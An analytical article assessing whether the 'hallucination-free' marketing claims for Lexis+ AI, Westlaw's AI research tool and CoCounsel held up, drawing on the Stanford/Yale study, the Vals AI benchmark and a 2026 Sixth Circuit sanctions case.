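American lawyers do much of their research in two databases, Thomson Reuters' Westlaw and its rival from LexisNexis. In 2023, both companies launched services that retrieve legal documents and use a language model to answer questions from them. Lawyers had reason to be wary because a New York lawyer had just faced sanctions for citing fake cases generated by ChatGPT.

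LexisNexis launched Lexis+ AI in October 2023, promising "hallucination-free linked legal citations". Thomson Reuters said that it avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content. Casetext, a legal technology company that Thomson Reuters bought that year for $650 million, said that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts". None of these claims contains a percentage, but promising to eliminate such errors amounts to claiming a 100% reduction in them.

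*Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025), a study by researchers at Stanford and Yale, tested the promise. It first appeared as a preprint in May 2024. Both companies disputed the results.

### How the researchers tested the tools

Magesh and colleagues assembled 202 questions and preregistered them on March 22, 2024, meaning that they filed them with a research registry before running the test. This prevented them from keeping only the questions on which the tools did badly. There were four types:

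- 80 general research questions, such as what the four factors of fair use are
- 70 questions that depend on the place or date, such as whether employers in the Sixth Circuit, a group of four states, must accommodate a disability that makes commuting difficult
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case showing that a pedestrian can be charged with theft for absorbing sunlight that would have reached someone's solar panels
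- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote a court's opinion

The researchers pasted each question into the legal tools and recorded the full answer. For comparison, they put the same questions to GPT-4 without retrieval. People with legal training then graded every answer by hand.

### A dispute over the product

The first version of the study covered Lexis+ AI and Thomson Reuters's Ask Practical Law AI, which searches practical guides and articles by the company's own lawyers, not cases and statutes. Ask Practical Law AI answered 18% of the questions accurately, compared with 65% for Lexis+ AI.

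In its statement in Artificial Lawyer's *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters objected that the product was not intended for this kind of legal research and said the right tool was Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The legal technology blog LawSites agreed that the study had compared products that were not comparable. Daniel Ho, one of the researchers, told the blog that Thomson Reuters had not granted three requests for access to the Westlaw tool.

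The objection was sound, since a system cannot retrieve a case that its corpus does not contain, but Thomson Reuters had made the fairer test impossible. Its competitor LexisNexis advertised the weak comparison in *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses*, which said that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers at more than three times the rate of the Thomson Reuters product but conceded that a true head-to-head comparison had been difficult.

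Thomson Reuters then provided access to the Westlaw tool, and the researchers ran the questions on it between May 23 and 27. It answered 42% of them accurately, and its answers to 33% contained a hallucination. Both rates were about twice those of Ask Practical Law AI. With the right product in the comparison, LexisNexis's tool gave about one and a half times as many accurate answers as Thomson Reuters's, down from more than three times as many.

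The new test is also somewhat relevant to Casetext's claim. Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters* (2024) reports that a Thomson Reuters spokesperson confirmed that the Westlaw tool "leverages innovations in Casetext". However, the researchers did not test CoCounsel itself.

### What the companies and the researchers counted

Magesh and colleagues counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained any false statement or cited a source that did not support what it said. An answer was incomplete if the tool refused, gave irrelevant information or left key statements without a citation. An answer was accurate if it was correct and properly supported.

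LexisNexis promised only that each linked citation leads to a real document. In answer to one test question, Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law that made unauthorized camping on state land a crime, and cited *Byrd v. State*. The citation was free of hallucination by LexisNexis's definition because the case is real. But the Missouri Supreme Court struck the law down in that case, so a lawyer who relied on the answer would have told a client that an invalid law was in force.

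Westlaw's tool made similar mistakes. It cited the US Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the rule that a lender who receives the collateral for a fraudulent loan has recovered part of the money, but the court had held the opposite.

Jeffrey Pfeifer, LexisNexis's chief product officer, told LawSites that the researchers took "a wider position" on what a hallucination is, and that the company's own analysis showed a much lower rate. The researchers reply that under the narrow definition, a tool could cite *Brown v. Board of Education*, the school desegregation case, in answer to every question and still be "hallucination-free". They also mention a user's report that Lexis+ AI cited cases from 2025 in early 2024, which would count as hallucination even under the narrow definition.

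The companies' objection to the definition is weak, and Thomson Reuters later supplied the best argument against that objection. Mike Dahn, the head of Westlaw product management, points out in *How Harmful Are Errors in AI Research Results?* (2024) that customers will be at least as concerned about real cases that are wrong for the question as about invented ones. He therefore prefers the word "errors".

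Dahn had said on the LawNext podcast that retrieval reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero", and the study quoted this against the company. LawSites noted that Dahn was describing the Westlaw tool, which the first version of the study had not tested, and went on to talk about made-up case names and statutes. The correction is fair. The study's figures do not refute a claim only about invented cases, because most of its published examples involve real ones. But a customer who heard only "nearly zero" would have expected far fewer errors than the Westlaw tool made.

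The causes of the errors differed between the tools. The researchers compared the answers with the documents that each tool listed as retrieved, and an error could have several causes. Poor retrieval contributed to 47% of the hallucinated answers from Lexis+ AI but only 20% of those from the Westlaw tool. Faulty reasoning contributed to 28% of them for Lexis+ AI and 61% for the Westlaw tool. Better search would have helped Lexis+ AI more, while the Westlaw tool more often retrieved relevant documents but misinterpreted them.

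### How much the tools reduced errors

The appendix to the study gives the number of hallucinated and incomplete answers. The rest were accurate.

| Answers to 202 questions | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without retrieval | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) |
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) |
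| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) |

These counts give the following gains over GPT-4.

| Compared with GPT-4 | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw tool | Ask Practical Law AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute reduction in hallucinated answers | 26.2 points | 10.4 points | 26.2 points |
| Relative reduction | 61% | 24% | 61% |
| Questions per hallucinated answer avoided | about 4 | about 10 | about 4 |
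| Change in accurate answers | +16.3 points | −6.4 points | −28.7 points |
| Relative reduction, leaving out incomplete answers | 56% | 7% | 2% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), the researchers' own summary, calls the reduction "a substantial improvement". LexisNexis could have truthfully advertised that its tool gave 61% fewer hallucinated answers than GPT-4 and a third more answers that were accurate. It had instead promised what sounded like zero hallucinations, but about one in six of its tool's answers was false or misleading.

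Ask Practical Law AI also reduced hallucinations by 61%, but it was far less useful because it did so mostly by not answering. When it answered directly, it hallucinated almost as often as GPT-4. Much of the Westlaw tool's gain also came from incomplete answers, and it gave fewer accurate answers than GPT-4.

### A weak baseline

GPT-4 was a weak baseline. To make its answers comparable with those of the legal tools, Magesh and colleagues instructed it to cite case law, which it had to do from memory, and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary". The prompt probably turned some refusals into wrong answers, so it may account for part of the 61%.

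The baseline suits the companies' claims, which were about how retrieval affects a language model's hallucinations. It may have isolated that effect fairly well for the Westlaw tool, because that tool appeared to run on GPT-4. But a law firm also needs to know whether a legal database is better than ordinary web search, and the study had no simple-retrieval baseline to test this.

### Were the questions too unusual?

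Thomson Reuters also objected to the questions, saying in a post on the augmented study that the researchers had included types it "very rarely or never" saw from customers. It said its internal tests showed about 90% accuracy. Two lawyers graded each answer in those tests, and a more senior lawyer settled disagreements. The post doesn't include the test questions or the counts.

The researchers accept part of this. They deliberately made the test difficult to find out whether retrieval had solved hallucinations, and they did not present their rates as estimates for everyday use. They add that only the companies know what customers ask. So the 33% is not the share of bad answers that a typical Westlaw customer received in 2024.

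The results by type of question show how far the objection goes.

| Hallucinated answers | Questions | GPT-4 | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research | 80 | 34 | 16 | 27 |
| Dependent on place or date | 70 | 34 | 13 | 29 |
| False premise | 22 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Simple facts | 30 | 17 | 1 | 5 |

Westlaw customers are probably least likely to ask questions with false premises and questions about simple facts. Leaving those out would raise the Westlaw tool's hallucination rate from 33% to 37%. The general research questions also include some unusual ones, such as bar exam problems and questions about how one old Supreme Court case treated another. But 30 of the general research questions ask for a well-known rule or doctrine, with no irrelevant text added, and the Westlaw tool hallucinated on 12 of them. On 20 of those 30, it hallucinated nine times, GPT-4 once, and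 Lexis+ AI never. These groups are small, but nothing in them suggests that unusual questions caused the high rate.

The 30 simple factual questions made the Westlaw tool look better. It gave 21 fewer hallucinated answers than GPT-4 overall, and these questions account for 12 of that difference, but it answered 23 of them incompletely. On the other 172 questions, its relative gain over GPT-4 falls from 24% to 13%, while that of Lexis+ AI falls only from 61% to 53%.

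Strict grading is a better explanation for some of the gap between the study and the company's 90%. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a single false statement, even in a side remark. The Westlaw tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. Excluding incomplete answers, Lexis+ AI hallucinated in 21% of its answers and the Westlaw tool in 44%. If errors were equally likely in every stretch of text, Lexis+ AI would have hallucinated in about 31% of its answers had they been as long as Westlaw's. Length could therefore explain a little under half of the difference between the two tools.

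### Leaks, grading and chance

Forty of the questions came word for word from existing collections, 20 from a bar exam course and 20 from LegalBench, a public set of legal tasks. GPT-4 may have seen some of them in training, which would make the gain from the legal tools look too small. GPT-4 got only one of the LegalBench questions wrong, but missed nine of the bar exam questions. Search-time contamination is unlikely because the legal tools searched their publishers' own collections, not the open web. The researchers have since published half of their questions, answers and grades, and kept the rest private for future tests.

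To check the grading, a fourth person graded 48 of the answers without seeing the first grades. The two sets of grades matched on 85.4% of these answers (kappa 0.77), which is good agreement for legal questions and much better than GPT-4o's agreement with human assessors in the TREC test.

Chance cannot explain the main results. The 95% interval for the Westlaw tool's hallucination rate is about 26% to 39%, far above the 10% that the company's internal tests might suggest. The widest possible interval for the gain of Lexis+ AI over GPT-4 is 16 to 36 percentage points. The Westlaw tool's gain is less certain, because its widest possible interval is −1.5 to 22 points, though the real one is probably narrower.

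### Updated products

LexisNexis also objected that the study was out of date. Pfeifer told LawSites that the company had released a new version of Lexis+ AI in late April 2024, after the tests, and that it addressed many of the problems. The objection is valid, and the researchers acknowledge that their results do not cover the new version. But it doesn't justify the earlier advertising, because the researchers tested the product that customers were using when LexisNexis called its citations hallucination-free.

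Informal checks after the first version of the study were too small to settle anything. In one published example, Ask Practical Law AI had accepted the false premise that Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg dissented in *Obergefell*, the same-sex marriage case. Greg Lambert, who manages research services at a law firm, tried the same example on the Westlaw tool, which corrected the mistake. His check supported the complaint about the choice of product, but one right answer gives almost no information about an error rate.

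### ChatGPT and lawyers take the same test

*VLAIR* (2025), a later evaluation by the AI testing company Vals AI, supplied two of the missing baselines. It compared three specialist products (Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage), ChatGPT with web search, and lawyers from a US firm who could use any research tool except generative AI. Large law firms wrote the 200 questions and the reference answers. Vals AI collected the participants' answers in July 2025 and later discarded one question because it contained an error.

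Lawyers and law librarians graded the answers without knowing who had produced them, and at least two people graded each answer. Accuracy counted for 50% of the overall score, the quality of the cited sources for 40%, and clarity and presentation for 10%.

The specialist products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy, and ChatGPT scored 80%. With about 200 questions, such small differences could easily be due to chance. The specialist products scored an average of 6 points higher on sources. Their databases seem to have improved the citations but not the answers. ChatGPT scored higher on sources only for questions that needed the latest information.

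All four AI products scored higher overall than the lawyers, at 74% to 78% compared with 69%. The lawyers wrote shorter answers and often lost marks for leaving out part of the reference answer, but fewer of their answers scored zero. They also did better on four of the ten types of question, including those that needed judgement or more context. The AI products lead under this scoring system, but some clients might prefer a short answer that is reliably usable.

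Vals AI also reports larger margins. The AI products beat the lawyers on 150 questions, by an average of 31 points. Where the lawyers did better, they led by an average of 9 points. Together, these margins would give the AI products an average lead of about 21 points, but their lead in the overall scores is only 5 to 9 points. These margins may be based on something else, such as the best AI answer to each question.

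Alexi's press release about the results describes its 80% accuracy, compared with the lawyers' 71%, as "a 9-point or 13% relative advantage". Both figures are right, and readers can check them because the release also states the two scores.

These scores cannot show whether Westlaw or LexisNexis had improved, because neither took part. Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes that all the market leaders were missing, although an earlier Vals AI report on other legal tasks had included CoCounsel. Vendors could withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major vendor took part but did not want its results made public. If vendors with poor scores are more likely to withdraw, the published results will make legal AI products as a group look better than they are.

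An accuracy of 80% also doesn't mean a hallucination rate of 20%. Graders in the Vals AI study could give partial marks for incomplete answers, whereas the Stanford researchers counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained even one false statement. Vals AI also specified which jurisdiction the products should search, which removed one source of error. Scores averaged 14 points lower on the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction.

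### A brief drafted with CoCounsel

In April 2026, the Sixth Circuit, a US appeals court, dealt with errors from a more recent legal product in *United States v. Farris*. The court had appointed a lawyer, Steven Howe, to represent a man appealing his sentence. A member of Howe's staff uploaded documents from the case to CoCounsel, which Howe's office had acquired in August 2025, and used it to write a first draft of the brief. Howe then worked on the draft for six hours. The judges became suspicious partly because the file was named "CoCounsel Skill Results".

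Every authority the judges questioned was real, but three quotations did not appear in the cited sources, and the judges could not find similar wording anywhere else. The brief also claimed that the court in *United States v. Washington* had reversed a longer sentence for a defendant's role in a crime, when it had upheld one. Howe admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly.

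The court refused to pay Howe for the appeal, replaced him and sent its opinion to disciplinary officials. It held that citing real cases "does not absolve him", and pointed to the Stanford study as a reason for caution even with tools from trusted companies. The court's standard here is much closer to the researchers' definition than to a promise of working links.

The ruling is about a lawyer's duties, and one bad brief cannot give CoCounsel's error rate, since nobody counted the good ones. The case does show that a current legal product can still contribute to invented quotations, which is hard to reconcile with Casetext's 2023 claim that CoCounsel does not make up facts.

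Howe's case also tests Dahn's argument that most errors do little harm because lawyers check the original sources. Dahn reports that lawyers told the company before launch that they would never trust an AI answer without checking it. Howe relied on one without checking it, and his client's appeal had to start again with new briefs. Dahn is right that ordinary research habits would have caught these errors, but a vendor can't assume that every customer has those habits.

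### How the advertising changed

LexisNexis has gradually moved away from its original slogan. An article by one of its executives has appeared under three titles: *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations* and, in Britain, *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Linked Legal Citations*. The British version also omits "hallucination-free" when it quotes the launch slogan.

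In its reply to the study, LexisNexis wrote that "our promise to you is not perfection" but repeated that all linked citations were hallucination-free. By May 2025, it was listing ways in which Lexis+ AI "reduces" the risk of hallucination. In August 2025, it told users to check every linked citation before using it in legal documents or advice.

Thomson Reuters had warned users from the start that the tool could occasionally produce inaccuracies. That warning, posted on the tool's home page, was more accurate than the company's marketing. In August 2024, Dahn went further and wrote that lawyers would have to check every answer even if only 1% contained errors.

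### Which figures are out of date

The rates of 17% for Lexis+ AI and 33% for the Westlaw tool are for products from the spring of 2024, so they shouldn't be taken as current. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study covered neither LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, nor the version of CoCounsel released in August 2025. The comparison with GPT-4 is also out of date, because newer models make fewer errors without retrieval and can search the web. Thomson Reuters' 90% figure and LexisNexis's "three times" figure are out of date as well.

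The Vals AI scores are more recent, but the products and ChatGPT have had more than a year to change since July 2025. The old figures remain good evidence about what the companies promised in 2023 and 2024. A firm choosing a tool now should ask for results on the current version or run its own test.

| Step | What it showed for the legal tools |
|---|---|
| What was counted | LexisNexis promised links to real documents. The researchers also counted false statements and citations that did not support the answer. |
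| Size of the gain | Compared with GPT-4, Lexis+ AI gave 61% fewer hallucinated answers and the Westlaw tool 24% fewer. Neither came close to zero. |
| Baseline | GPT-4 had no retrieval and an instruction not to hedge. In a later test, ChatGPT with web search was as accurate as three specialist products. |
| Questions | They were deliberately hard, so the rates do not describe everyday use. The Westlaw tool also failed on many plain questions. |
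| Leaks | GPT-4 may have seen 40 of the questions, which would make the tools' gains look too small. |
| Grading and chance | Graders agreed on 85% of a sample. The gain for Lexis+ AI was clearly larger than chance, but the Westlaw tool's was less certain. |
| Tests by other people | Vals AI found specialist products useful in 2025, but Westlaw and LexisNexis were absent. |
| Missing details | Thomson Reuters reported 90% accuracy without its questions or counts, and LexisNexis reported a "much lower" error rate without a figure. |
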